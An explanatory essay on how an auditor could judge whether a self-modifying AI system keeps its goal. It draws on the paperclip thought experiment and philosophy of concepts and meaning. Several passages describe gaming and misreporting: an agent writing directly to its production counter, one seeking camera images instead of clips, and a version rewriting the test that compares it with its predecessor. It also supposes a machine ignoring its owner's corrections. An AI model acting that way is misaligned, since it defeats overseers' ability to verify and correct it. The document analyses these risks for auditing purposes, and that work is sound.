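# Judging whether a self-modifying AI system keeps the same goal

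## What has to stay the same: goals, concepts and self-modification

A self-modifying AI system can change its own code, its stored memories or the numerical settings it learned in training, and it may be able to build its own successor. After such a change, a developer or an outside auditor may need to know whether the new version pursues the same goal as the old one. A goal can survive an almost complete rewrite or be lost through a one-line edit, and the two cases may look alike from outside.

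The stock example is an agent that makes paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an AI whose only fundamental goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the region its actions could ever affect. Bostrom used it to argue that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. Suppose a company owns such an agent, version A, which runs its factory and then rewrites itself as version B. When the owner asks version B what it is doing, it gives the answer version A always gave, that it makes paperclips.

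For version B to have version A's goal, the word "paperclip" has to cover the same objects as before. Version B also has to pursue those objects for their own sake rather than, say, to keep its owner content while it works on something else. Version A also left some cases unsettled. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples count as paperclips, or C-clamps, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at the first use, or clips in a simulated world. He also asks about ordinary clips that nobody could ever use, because the agent is turning all the paper and people into more clips. That case matters for safety, since an agent whose clips must have some chance of being useful would be much less dangerous. If version B answers a question that version A left open, the new answer may be a refinement, which specifies the same goal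 more fully, or a replacement, which substitutes a different goal.

### Four questions that are easily run together

Someone who asks whether version B is "still the same" may mean the system, the vehicle of its goal, the content of its goal, or its behaviour. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the goal, such as a line of code or a pattern of activations (the numbers that pass through a neural network as it runs). The content is the set of conditions under which the goal counts as achieved. The factory's owner has most reason to care about content. Any one of the four can stay the same while the others change.

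Suppose version A keeps its hardware, memories and accounts, but replaces the code that holds its paperclip goal with a goal of making thumbtacks, and starts making them. The goal's vehicle and content have changed, and so has the machine's behaviour, but most people would probably call it the same machine with a new purpose. The psychological criterion of personal identity gives this view some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, this criterion makes a later person the same as an earlier one if overlapping chains of strong psychological connections join the two, and join the earlier person to nobody else. These connections include memories, intentions, beliefs, goals and similarities of character. Since goals are only one kind of connection, a system could lose its goal and still meet the criterion.

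The chains are meant to solve an old puzzle. A retired general remembers capturing an enemy standard as an officer, and the officer remembered stealing apples as a boy, but the general has forgotten the apples. If identity required direct memory, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, yet the general would not be the boy. Overlapping links remove the contradiction by connecting the general to the boy through the officer. But they can mislead someone tracking a goal. Version 40 of a program can share most of its features with version 39, which shares most of its features with version 38, and so on back to the start, while the goal shifts slightly at each step until nothing of the original goal remains.

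The rival biological criterion ties a person's survival to a continuous living organism. Software has no organism, and hardware is a poor substitute because, as Bostrom observes, software agents can easily switch bodies or duplicate themselves exactly. Two duplicates of version A would both have its goal, though neither would be its only continuation.

The vehicle, here the text of an instruction, can be the same while the system, the content and the behaviour all differ. Suppose version A's code contains an instruction to maximise the number of objects that pass a function named "is_paperclip". An engineer copies it, character for character, into another firm's machine, where the function of that name tests for staples. The copy has a different content because a line of code gets its content from everything it calls on. Petersen quotes a similar remark of Bostrom's, that the definition of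 a term like "happiness" has to bottom out in the primitives of the programming language, such as mathematical operators and memory addresses. So version B could keep the goal line untouched and still end up with a different goal, if the rewrite changed the image classifier that decides what passes the test.

The goal's content can also stay the same while the code and the behavior change. Version A might build a new machine from scratch that uses a neural network where version A used written code, yet counts exactly the same objects as paperclips. The new machine might make no paperclips for its first ten years, because it calculates that mining and research into stronger, lighter materials will yield more in the end. An inspector who knew only its output would wrongly conclude that the goal had changed.

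Behaviour can also mislead in the opposite direction, when machines with different goals act alike. A rival's machine, unrelated to version A, might have been trained with a reward whenever a camera showed a large pile of paperclips. It may make clips at the same rate and in the same way as version A. But this reward can teach a system to seek the image of a pile rather than the pile itself, and Petersen describes the natural result, an agent that learns to stare at photographs. The production figures will not distinguish the two machines until somebody puts a photograph in front of the camera.

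### Goals, concepts and what it is to have them

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. In Petersen's example, the paperclip agent has an instrumental goal of mining ore, which it keeps only as long as mining helps it get raw materials. Bostrom argues that agents will tend to protect their final goals from alteration, but he makes no such claim for instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will routinely change as it learns more. So if version A mined ore and version B buys scrap steel, that is weak evidence that anything important has changed. The reverse case, where version B still makes paperclips but now as a means to something else, is harder to judge.

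A goal of making paperclips involves the concept of a paperclip, so whether version B still has the goal depends largely on whether it has kept that concept. Two thoughts share a concept when they are about the same subject and the thinker can rely on this in its reasoning. Suppose that version A stored the belief that paperclips rust, and version B finds a bin of paperclips in a damp room and concludes that they will rust. If the old belief and the new thought about the bin involve the same concept, the inference is good without an extra premise that the paperclips in the belief are the same sort of thing as those in the bin.

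A thinker's conception is its understanding of a concept at a given time, which consists of its beliefs about the subject, its ways of recognising instances and the inferences it is ready to draw. Version A may have recognised paperclips by the glint of bent steel wire, while version B uses an X-ray scanner and knows that some clips are plastic. Their conceptions differ, but their concepts may still be the same. Some confusion arises because many psychologists use "concept" to mean the stored information about a category, which is a conception in the sense used here. In their usage, a large enough change of belief is more or less by definition a change of concept.

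Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have a goal. According to interpretationism, to have a goal is to behave in a way that is best explained by having that goal. What happens inside the system matters only if it affects what the system does or would do, so two machines that would act alike in every possible situation have the same goal. On this view, the camera-trained machine differs from version A because it would act differently if someone held up a photograph, even if nobody ever does.

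Representationalism is the view that having a goal means having an inner state that represents that goal. A representationalist can accept that two machines could act alike in every situation and still have different goals, because the states that guide them represent different things. Petersen says in a footnote that he leans towards the arguments of Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, on how to attribute goal content. An auditor who agrees with Petersen needs behavioural tests that cover a very wide range of situations, while one who disagrees will also want to examine the system's internal states.

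### How a system can change itself

Self-modification is any change that a system brings about in its own code, weights, memory or successor. A successor is the later version or new system that results. Petersen uses "successor" more narrowly, for a future self or descendant connected to the agent by a shared goal. A successor in his sense keeps the goal by definition, so testing whether a successor has kept the goal requires the broader sense.

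Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might swap memories, download skills and radically modify their cognitive architecture. For systems built around a trained model a finer division is useful, and it runs roughly in order of reach:

- The agent edits its memory or its prompts, meaning its stored notes and the written instructions that it reads before a task. Version A might leave itself a note that plastic clips now count. People can usually read such a change and undo it, though one note can redirect everything the agent does afterwards.
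- It edits the code around the model. This is the ordinary software that feeds the model information, passes its commands to tools and decides when a job is finished. Version A could alter the routine that counts finished clips and leave the model alone.
- It changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the network responds. Further training on examples of the agent's own choosing could shift both what the network recognises as a paperclip and what it does about paperclips. Nobody can simply read the effect off the numbers.
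- It builds a successor. Nothing of the old system need remain in the new one, so there may be no original line or weight to compare with its replacement.
- It edits the checks that compare versions. Suppose the company accepts a new version only if it sorts a thousand photographs into paperclips and other objects just as version A did. If version A can rewrite that test, a pass by version B is worth very little. An edit of this kind may be tiny, but it can spoil the evidence about every other change.

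Present systems do a growing part of the work on their successors, but not all of it. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously and adds, "We are not there yet." Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports a later figure from the company, which covers work under human supervision. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of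 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The time available for comparing one version with the next is now a policy question. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. According to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a frontier model to build a more capable one, and Anthropic has so far committed to 14 days. An auditor would have only that waiting period to compare version A with version B before version B began work on version C.

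### The order of the task

Anyone judging version B must first choose a test of sameness. Philosophers have developed such tests mainly for concepts, and they disagree about what the tests should compare. On the matching model, two states express the same concept if each, taken alone, has the same content or role. On the relational model, two states express the same concept if they are linked in the right way, however much they differ. Either test must be adapted for goals, because a goal involves more than its subject. An agent that makes paperclips and an agent that destroys them may share the concept of a paperclip but have different goals.

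After that, the auditor applies the test to whatever evidence is available. If version A holds its goal as a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome so that the agent prefers higher expected scores, the auditor can read the rule and may be able to prove something about whether version B will follow it. If version B has a new ontology, meaning its world model distinguishes different things and states, somebody has to translate the old goal into the new terms before comparing the two versions' goals. In a trained system, behaviour comes from weights set by training and no programmer wrote the goal down, so the auditor has to work from what the system does and what researchers can find inside it.

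## Comparing what two states mean

On the matching model, an auditor works out separately what each version's goal means, then checks whether the two meanings agree. Schroeter and Schroeter reject this model in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, but they state precisely what it requires. The two patterns of understanding must match, and the match must both explain why the thinker takes the subject to be the same and guarantee that it is. An auditor using this model could in principle judge whether the goal is the same from the two versions alone, with no record of how one led to the other.

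Philosophers who accept the model disagree about what has to match for two states to have the same meaning. The loosest test requires only that the two states refer to the same thing. A stricter one, from Gottlob Frege, requires that no rational thinker could accept one thought and doubt the other. The strictest requires that both states play the same role in all of the thinker's reasoning.

### Same reference

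A word's reference is the thing or kind it picks out. Whole thoughts have satisfaction conditions, which are the circumstances in which a belief is true or a desire is fulfilled. Under the reference test, two goals are the same if the same circumstances would fulfil both, even if the agents think of those circumstances differently.

In the standard example, early observers named a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright object in the morning sky Phosphorus, and both turned out to be Venus. Philosophers in the tradition of John Stuart Mill and Bertrand Russell hold that a name contributes only the object it names to a thought, so the thought that Hesperus is bright and the thought that Phosphorus is bright have the same content. By the same reasoning, version A, which recognised clips by the glint of steel wire, and version B, which uses an X-ray scanner, have the same goal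 if they pick out the same objects. An owner who cares only about what comes off the production line may accept this standard.

But different goals can pick out the same events for years, as with the machine trained on camera images. Suppose the factory has a counter that goes up whenever a finished paperclip drops into a bin. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips and an agent whose goal is to raise the counter will act alike until an engineer adds a port that lets the machine write to the counter directly. The second agent will then enter an enormous number and no longer need to make paperclips. Sameness of reference in the cases that have come up is therefore far too weak a test for goals. A usable version must also cover possible cases that have never occurred in the factory.

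Even that is too weak for some purposes. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus, so in every possible situation, anything that fulfils the goal of landing on one also fulfils the goal of landing on the other. Yet a space probe that wants to land on Hesperus, and has not learned that the two are one planet, will ignore a map marked "Phosphorus". Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, explain the principle involved. If an agent wants a result and believes it will not get it without doing a certain thing, then other things being equal it will try to do that thing. The result it wants has to be the same as the result in the belief, and Fodor and Lepore think it plausible that even logically equivalent contents would not be enough. A probe that wants to reach Hesperus and believes that reaching Phosphorus takes a ten-minute burn has no reason to fire its engine until it learns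 that they are the same planet.

### Frege's test

Frege, a German logician, explained such cases by distinguishing a name's reference from its sense, the way it presents its object. In *Individuating Fregean sense*, Speaks quotes and examines Frege's criterion that two sentences have the same sense if anyone who accepts either must immediately accept the other. The judge must be ideal, because someone who knows no German, or who is drunk or exhausted, may doubt one of two German sentences for reasons unrelated to sense. But a sober and rational observer who understood both names could believe that Hesperus appears in the evening and doubt that Phosphorus does, so the names differ in sense.

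The test extends to goals. Branquinho's *On the Individuation of Fregean Propositions* discusses a version by the philosopher Gareth Evans, on which nobody can coherently take conflicting attitudes to the same thought at the same time. Branquinho's examples are pairs such as belief and disbelief, or certainty and doubt, but wanting something and being indifferent to it seem to conflict in the same way. A rational agent could want more paperclips and not care what the counter shows, so making clips and raising the counter are different goals from the day the factory opens, before anybody fits the port.

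Frege's test is strict enough that it can produce false alarms. Suppose version A's goal is to make paperclips, version B's is to make objects that pass a certain scan, and the scan would pass all paperclips and nothing else in any factory that could exist. A rational thinker could still wonder whether an object that passed was a paperclip. The goals therefore differ under Frege's test, though the system's owner would probably lose nothing by the change.

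A greater difficulty is that no single mind need ever hold both version A's goal and version B's. Branquinho points out that Evans did not mean his criterion to settle questions about different thinkers or different times. An auditor could not get round this by giving version B the text of version A's goal and asking whether it could want either goal without the other. Version B would interpret the word "paperclip" in its own way, so it would find a match even if version A had meant something else.

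Speaks argues that Frege's test has this trouble everywhere. To find out whether two of one person's sentences differ in sense, philosophers usually imagine somebody else considering corresponding sentences, so they need a rule for which sentences correspond. Identical spelling is not enough. In an example of Saul Kripke's, Peter hears of a pianist and a statesman, both named Paderewski, does not realise that they are one man, and can sensibly doubt whether Paderewski is Paderewski. If identically spelled sentences always corresponded, Peter's doubt would show that the name differs in sense from itself even for Paul, who was never confused. The rule has to pick out sentences with the same sense as the originals, but sameness of sense is what the test was supposed to establish.

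Branquinho's own extension of the test over time is similarly circular. He proposes that two thoughts differ if a rational thinker could take conflicting attitudes to them at different times while retaining the earlier attitude throughout. Without the retention condition, an ordinary change of mind would count as a change of content. Suppose version A refused to count clips too flimsy to use, and version B counts them. If version B has retained version A's attitude, the two verdicts must concern different contents, but if it has dropped the attitude, it may have changed its mind. Nobody can tell which without already knowing whether the content stayed the same. Branquinho accepts this, and holds that the principle only confirms verdicts already supplied by some theory of content.

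### Same role in reasoning

Inferential-role theories are one candidate for that prior theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* attributes versions of them to Wilfrid Sellars, Gilbert Harman, Ned Block and Robert Brandom, among others. On these theories, a word gets its meaning from the inferences in which a thinker uses it. "And" is the simplest case. A person who grasps it will infer "A" from "A and B", and "A and B" from "A" together with "B". The role of "paperclip" is much larger, and includes the inferences from "this is a paperclip" to "this will hold a few sheets together", "this is smaller than a car" and "this will rust in the damp".

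Such theories can account for Hesperus and Phosphorus, because an observer who did not know that they were one planet would draw different conclusions from the two names. They also draw finer distinctions than Frege's test, because every difference in inference matters. Suppose version A assumed that any paperclip would stick to a magnet, while version B knows that some are plastic. On the strictest version of the role test, the two versions have different concepts, and therefore different goals, even if they would sort every object in the factory alike.

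### Twin Earth

Two states can also have the same role and different references. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H2O. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. A speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth had the same inner states, and each inferred that the stuff he called "water" would quench his thirst. Yet the first man's word referred to H2O and his double's to XYZ. Putnam concluded that a speaker's inner states do not by themselves determine what his words mean.

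*Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination* (Schroeter and Schroeter, 2016) describes a similar case about communities from Tyler Burge. Bert believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, but would accept correction from a doctor who told him that arthritis affects only joints. His double lives among people whose word "arthritis" also covers the thigh complaint. The two men are alike inside but have different concepts.

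The same could happen with machines. Suppose two firms run exact copies of version A, and each copy treats its own firm's catalogue as the authority on what a paperclip is. One catalogue includes spiral clips and the other does not, but neither copy has checked its catalogue for them yet. Externalists, who hold that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings, could say that the copies already have different goals, even though an engineer comparing them bit by bit would find no difference.

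David Chalmers writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that if externalism is right, an AI system's beliefs and other attitudes probably depend on its environment as well as its internal computation. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), arguing that probing a system's internal features can't show what its states are about, because that depends on the system's relations to its environment and community.

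That conclusion seems too pessimistic when both versions work in one factory. Internalists reply to Putnam that the twins share a criterion, roughly "whatever liquid fills the lakes around here", which picks out H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other. Schroeter and Schroeter explain that the matching model then needs an extra condition, so that two states express the same concept if they share a criterion and occur in contexts that are alike in the relevant respects. If version B uses the same suppliers and catalogue as version A, their context is the same, and comparing their internals could show whether they also share a criterion. Twin Earth becomes a practical problem when the rewrite also changes the surroundings, for instance if version B moves to another firm or learns about clips from a simulator.

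Chalmers suggests that for many purposes researchers could limit themselves to narrow content, which depends only on internal states. Narrow content is not enough for comparing goals, because two systems can share it and still affect the world differently. A machine that fills warehouses with paperclips would have the same narrow content as an identical machine that fills a simulated warehouse, but only the first would use up real steel.

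It is an open question how far externalism applies to AI. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) presents it as a contingent fact about human languages, which holds partly because people defer to experts and to the history of a name. An artificial agent might do neither. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a language model can use words with their ordinary meanings because its training data come from people who use them that way. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that, on Kripke's account, a speaker borrows a word's reference only by intending to use it as others do. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument concerns the words that version B produces, and the state that controls its machinery could still be about something else.

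In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam said that whether he would add a footnote about XYZ when translating a Twin Earth speaker depended on why he was translating. But he thought a lexicographer should treat a difference in extension, the set of things a word applies to, as a difference in meaning. An auditor has good reason to do the same, because the extension of "paperclip" determines what the machine will make.

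### Why learning seems to change the goal

Version B has presumably gained knowledge, since that is a common reason for a rewrite. On the role test this alone gives it a new goal, by the following argument:

1. Some of the inferences that an agent draws with "paperclip" help to fix its concept of a paperclip.
2. If some of them do, all of them do.
3. So any change in those inferences changes the concept.
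4. A gain in knowledge about paperclips changes some of them.
5. A goal of making paperclips takes its content from that concept.
6. So an agent that learns something about paperclips changes its goal.

The second step relies on W. V. Quine's argument against the distinction between analytic truths, which hold by meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Without that distinction, we seem to have no principled way to treat "paperclips hold paper" as part of the meaning of "paperclip" and "paperclips rust" as only a fact about paperclips.

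The change also spreads beyond paperclips. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, "squirrel" connects to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia", and similar chains reach every word in the language. Holism is the view that meanings depend on one another in this way, so that a change in one changes all the rest. On this view, an agent that learned something new about koalas would end up with a slightly different goal for its factory. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, observe that large language models rest on a holistic idea of meaning, in which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words in the model. The same objection, that meanings are unstable, therefore arises for these models. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as unclear whether the kind of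 role theory that philosophers developed for people fits them at all.

Taken literally, holism has implausible consequences. Version A could lose its goal just by reading a delivery note, without rewriting itself. It could never change its mind about paperclips, since the old thought and the new one would have different contents. Nor could it validly draw a new conclusion about them, because "paperclip" would mean one thing in the premises and another in the conclusion. Holism therefore erases the distinction drawn earlier between a concept and a conception. Since agents plainly do learn about things they already want, it is more likely that the argument is mistaken than that every goal is so fragile.

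One way to resist the argument is to dispute its third step. Every vote helps determine who wins an election, but changing one vote rarely changes the winner. Likewise, every inference might help determine a meaning even if changing an inference doesn't always change the meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, full holism also needs the assumption that any difference in the facts that determine a meaning changes that meaning. Someone who rejects this assumption still has to say which differences affect the meaning.

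### A privileged core of inferences

Molecularists answer that only a small set of inferences fixes a concept, so a thinker's other beliefs can change while the concept stays the same. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives the example that "chase" might mean "try to catch", a meaning that people with very different theories of the world can share. Christopher Peacocke's version gives each concept a possession condition, which states what a thinker must be disposed to do to have it. To have the concept "and", a thinker must find the two inferences given above compelling without needing any further reason to accept them.

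For version A, the core might be that a paperclip is an object made to hold sheets of paper together and able to do so at least once. Version B could then learn about rust, plastic and koalas without changing its goal. Its goal would change if it stopped inferring "this can hold paper" from "this is a paperclip". This answer would be convenient for an assessor, who could then compare the two versions using a checklist.

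Quine's challenge applies again to the choice of core. If every clip that version A met could hold paper, we cannot tell from its record whether this ability was part of its concept of a clip or just something it believed about clips. Critics also argue that people can coherently doubt almost any inference proposed for a core. A curator could wonder whether some early paperclips were made only as badges and still be thinking about paperclips. The core uses the words "hold", "sheet" and "paper", so a change in what version B means by "paper" would also change its goal.

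Choosing what belongs to the core of a goal is a less serious problem for an artefact than for a person. A company can specify that usefulness is part of the goal, much as a contract defines its terms, without having to discover an existing core. But this works only if somebody wrote the goal down, and the meanings of the words in the definition can still change.

### Similarity in place of identity

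Many holists instead give up on sameness and hold that version B means something close enough to what version A meant by "paperclip". Paul Churchland proposed making this precise by treating a concept as a region in a space whose dimensions are features, so that concepts are more similar when their regions are nearer.

Fodor and Lepore object that nobody can define the similarity without relying on identity somewhere. A holist can't explain the similarity between the two versions' concepts by saying that they share most of their beliefs. They share the belief that paperclips hold paper, for example, only if they mean the same by "hold" and "paper", which the holist denies. Churchland's space has the same difficulty, because distance is defined only between points in a common space. If one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara,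 the first person's space has a dimension that the second's lacks. Churchland pointed to measures of similarity between neural networks with different numbers of units, but Fodor and Lepore reply that similarity between network states is not itself similarity of content.

They also doubt that similarity would be much use even if someone defined it. Any two things are similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which respect that is. Manufacturers design imitation diamonds to resemble real ones, but someone who wants diamonds does not want imitations. The kind of similarity is especially important for an agent that maximises. Suppose version B's concept differs from version A's only in including clips that snap at the first use, and the two agree on 999 of a thousand test photographs. If flimsy clips are the cheapest to make, version B may make nothing else, so a tiny difference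 between the concepts could determine the factory's entire output.

Two-factor theories partly solve the problem by splitting meaning into a wide part, roughly reference, and a narrow part, roughly role. An auditor could then count an inference as shared when its terms have the same reference in both versions, and measure similarity of role by the inferences shared. Fodor and Lepore ask what would connect the two parts, and why something with the narrow meaning of "water" could not refer to the number four. Their main objection also still applies, because this measure of similarity depends on identity of reference. That dependence is probably acceptable for an auditor if there is an independent way to determine what the terms refer to.

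Holists have other replies, which suit goals less well:

- Some count only the beliefs that matter in a given conversation. Two people who discuss sugar for their coffee need to agree only that it is sweet and what it looks like. A maximising agent pursues its goal in every context, including those where the two versions disagree.
- Some look to the inferences of a whole community or its experts. Expert opinion changes daily too, and version B may belong to no community.
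- Some look to the inferences a thinker ought to draw. The inferences people should make about gold's atomic number stay put while their beliefs about it change. This gives the stability that learning requires, but an auditor cannot read off from version B's code what it ought to infer.
- Eric Lormand suggested that each symbol has many meanings, so that some survive any change. Margolis and Laurence reply that many meanings are unstable for much the same reason as one.

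### What an assessor can take from each test

The reference test is most useful for finding cases where two possible goals differ. An auditor can assemble physical objects and situations, such as flimsy clips, staples and a counter with an open port, and see how each version treats them. With physical objects, the auditor doesn't first have to decide what either version means by its words. A single stable disagreement over what counts as a paperclip shows that the extension has changed. If the versions agree, the auditor knows only that the tests so far have found no difference, and should therefore spend most effort on whatever the machine could produce in bulk with the fewest resources.

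Frege's test works best when applied to one version at a time. The auditor can lead version B to believe that the counter no longer matches the number of clips, whether or not this is true, and watch whether B pursues clips or counter readings. If version A is still available, the auditor can run the same trial on it and compare the distinctions each version draws. Neither version has to interpret the other's goal.

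Comparing inferential roles can show what changed, but it cannot settle whether the goal survived, since any worthwhile upgrade would change some of those roles. New beliefs about where to buy wire concern how the system pursues the goal. A new inference from "snaps at first use" to "still a paperclip" bears on what the goal is, so the auditor should apply the reference test again. If the company has specified a core, the auditor can check each item in it, including what version B now counts as paper.

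Because the same internal state can mean different things in different surroundings, as in Twin Earth, the auditor also needs a record of each version's surroundings: its sensors, its suppliers, the catalogue it consults and the people whose corrections it accepts. If any of these changed along with the code, identical goal files are weak evidence of identical goals.

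## Tracing how one state descends from another

On the relational model, version B shares version A's concept of a paperclip if B's state descends from A's in the right way. Schroeter and Schroeter, who defend this form of the model, compare sharing a concept to belonging to the same family or biological species. Looking alike is neither necessary nor sufficient for belonging to the same family. An auditor who uses this model therefore needs a record of how version A became version B, which the matching model did not require.

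### How thoughts come to share a topic

*Concepts as shared regulative ideals* starts with an ordinary train of thought. Someone sees a photograph of Emmanuel Macron in his office and thinks that he is the youngest French head of state since Napoleon. She wonders whether he is shorter than Napoleon, notices the novel on his desk and remembers that he married his drama coach. All these thoughts seem to her to be about the same man, and she doesn't stop to check. She might also remember a childhood acquaintance named Emmanuel and strongly suspect that he became the president. Even if she becomes convinced that the two are the same person, this will never seem as trivial to her as the fact that Macron is Macron.

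The first set of thoughts is united by what Schroeter and Schroeter call the appearance of de jure sameness. They say it has three features. It is obvious, since the thinker treats the thoughts as being about one thing without any reasoning. It is rationally incontrovertible, since she can't imagine circumstances in which Macron is not Macron. It is epistemically basic, meaning that no evidence could strengthen it, because any evidence would be less certain than the identity itself. The appearance can still be false, and it disappears once she steps back and asks whether two of her thoughts were about the same person.

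Even if a machine has no appearances, it can have the matching dispositions. In *Thought coordination as concept identity*, a paper on the programme of the 2026 European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference, Murez (2026) describes two representations as coordinated if the thinker is immediately disposed to treat them as being about the same thing, without any further thought that they are. Version B would show this disposition if it applied version A's belief about rust directly to the clips in the damp room.

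Schroeter and Schroeter set five conditions for a theory of concepts:

- Cognitive difference: two thoughts involve different concepts if no apparent guarantee of sameness connects them, either directly or through a chain of other thoughts.
- Semantic difference: two thoughts involve different concepts if they refer to different things. This applies only to what they call strict concepts, such as the concept of Macron or of gold. A word like "here", which changes its reference with the speaker's location, does not express one.
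- Stability: concepts normally stay the same over time and between people who talk to each other.
- Flexibility: a concept can survive open-ended changes in what people believe about its subject. A sceptic can deny that Macron is president, or even that he is human, and still disagree with everyone else about Macron.
- Justifiability: people who have a concept can get closer to the truth about what it refers to, given relevant information and ideal reflection.

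They think the matching model is not flexible enough, and holism is the extreme case of that failure. The relational model, by contrast, can accommodate version B's discovery that some paperclips are plastic.

### Files and traditions

Schroeter and Schroeter explain the appearance of sameness by supposing that the mind has an unconscious filing system. Each mental file binds together a thinker's beliefs, memories and habits of recognition on one topic. Its contents change as she learns and forgets, but each stage keeps material from the one before. Schroeter and Schroeter call this series of overlapping stages a representational tradition.

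Language extends these traditions to other people. *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements* (Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh, 2020) gives an example in which one person says that Ruth Crawford Seeger was the most important American composer of the twentieth century, a second denies it, and a third asks who she is. The third person knows almost nothing about Crawford Seeger but is plainly asking about the same woman, so a shared understanding of her can't be what links the three remarks. The speakers' files are connected because they automatically process one another's words.

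Version A's file would be all the notes, recognition routines and plans that it treats as being about paperclips. If version B takes over that file, adds to it and corrects it, the two versions belong to the same tradition, no matter how differently they recognise paperclips.

### What a linked chain is about

Schroeter and colleagues require congruence as well as connectedness through a chain of links. The two speakers' understandings must be close enough that a single interpretation could fit both. Suppose another speaker joins the conversation and says that his uncle once saw her play drums for the Velvet Underground. His "her" connects to the earlier remarks in the usual way, but he has a different woman in mind, the drummer Moe Tucker. For strict concepts, Schroeter and Schroeter add that the interests behind the tradition must require one reference throughout.

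By default, interpreters consider the tradition as a whole. They start by presuming that everyone in it has been thinking about the same thing, and look for a content that would make this true. They do this by working out which interests have sustained and justified the tradition, and then what best serves those interests given the facts. For example, if people distinguish free actions from others in order to assign praise and blame, "free will" refers to whatever makes people accountable for what they do. If their main interest is in causal explanation, it may refer to something else.

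People can agree on the interests and still disagree about the content. Schroeter and colleagues describe two 2010 cases in which judges of the same federal court in Virginia had to decide whether Somali defendants were pirates. In the first case, the defendants had mistaken an American naval vessel for a merchant ship and fired on it. The facts of the second case were almost identical. Both judges recognised an interest in letting every state prosecute violence at sea and an interest in giving defendants fair warning of what counts as a crime. The first judge gave so much weight to fair warning that he kept to an 1820 definition, which required robbery. Two months later, the second judge held that piracy also covered armed attacks in which nobody took anything, and an appeals court eventually agreed.

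Similar disputes could arise about the factory. Perhaps people and machines there have kept track of paperclips because customers want something that will hold their papers. Clips that snap at the first use then fall outside the concept, whatever either version believes. If version B fills a warehouse with such clips, it may still have version A's goal but be mistaken about what would fulfil it. Allowing for this possibility is an advantage of the relational model. The warehouse would be full of useless clips whether version B was mistaken about its goal or had a new one, but a mistaken machine might respond to correction, while one with a new goal has no reason to.

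Whether the system has kept the same goal depends on whose interests count. Schroeter and Schroeter look for an interpretation that the participants in a tradition could justify to one another. Human participants correct each other, but a machine might ignore its owner's reasons completely. Counting the owner as a participant would then credit the machine with a goal that nothing inside it serves. It seems safer to count the owner's interests only as far as version B accepts the owner's corrections.

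Schroeter and Schroeter treat concepts as regulative ideals, or standards for how thinkers ought to manage their thoughts, and acknowledge that another account may better explain how someone actually reasons. An auditor could therefore use their method to work out what version B ought to make by the standards it inherited, but would have to look at version B's current state to predict what it will make.

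### Rival accounts of the link

*Critical Notice*, a review of the 2025 collection *Sharing Thoughts*, explains Kit Fine's account of coordination through inference. From "a is F" and "a is G", a thinker can conclude at once that something is both F and G. If the second premise were "b is G", she would also need the premise that a is b. Fine holds that the first inference is immediate because the two uses of "a" are coordinated, and that representations are coordinated only as parts of a larger system. His account can therefore distinguish "Hesperus" from "Phosphorus" without giving each name its own Fregean sense.

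François Recanati also uses mental files, but restricts coordination to one thinker at one time, because a reasoner making an inference has all the premises in mind at once, even if one came from memory and another from testimony. Version B's present states could then be coordinated with each other but not with version A's. For comparisons over time, Recanati adds another test, by which two ways of thinking differ if someone could believe one thing at first and a conflicting thing later without having changed her mind. *Critical Notice* objects that a change of mind seems to presuppose the link the test is supposed to establish, which is much the same circularity as in Branquinho's test.

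Sainsbury and Tye (2012) argue in *Seven Puzzles of Thought and How to Solve Them* for originalism, the theory that a concept's identity depends only on its origin, and not on its meaning or on what anyone knows about its subject. The usual test case for such theories is "Madagascar". According to Gareth Evans, the name referred to part of the African mainland until Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island. Mousavian and Zarepour (2018) observe in *Concept originalism, reference-shift and belief reports* that originalism can accommodate this case because it allows a concept's reference to shift. Schroeter and Schroeter instead divide the tradition, so that the early and late uses express different concepts. Their treatment suits an auditor better, because if a concept can keep its identity while its reference shifts, version B could have exactly the same concept as version A and still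 fill the factory with something else.

The most active current dispute is about whether coordination needs a link or only the reuse of one concept. Both sides start from a regress. Suppose that a machine could combine two records about paperclips only if it had a statement that "paperclip" meant the same in both. That statement would contain its own terms, and the machine would need further statements to connect those terms to the records. The philosopher John Campbell used such a regress to argue that thinkers must take some sameness for granted when they reason, without representing it.

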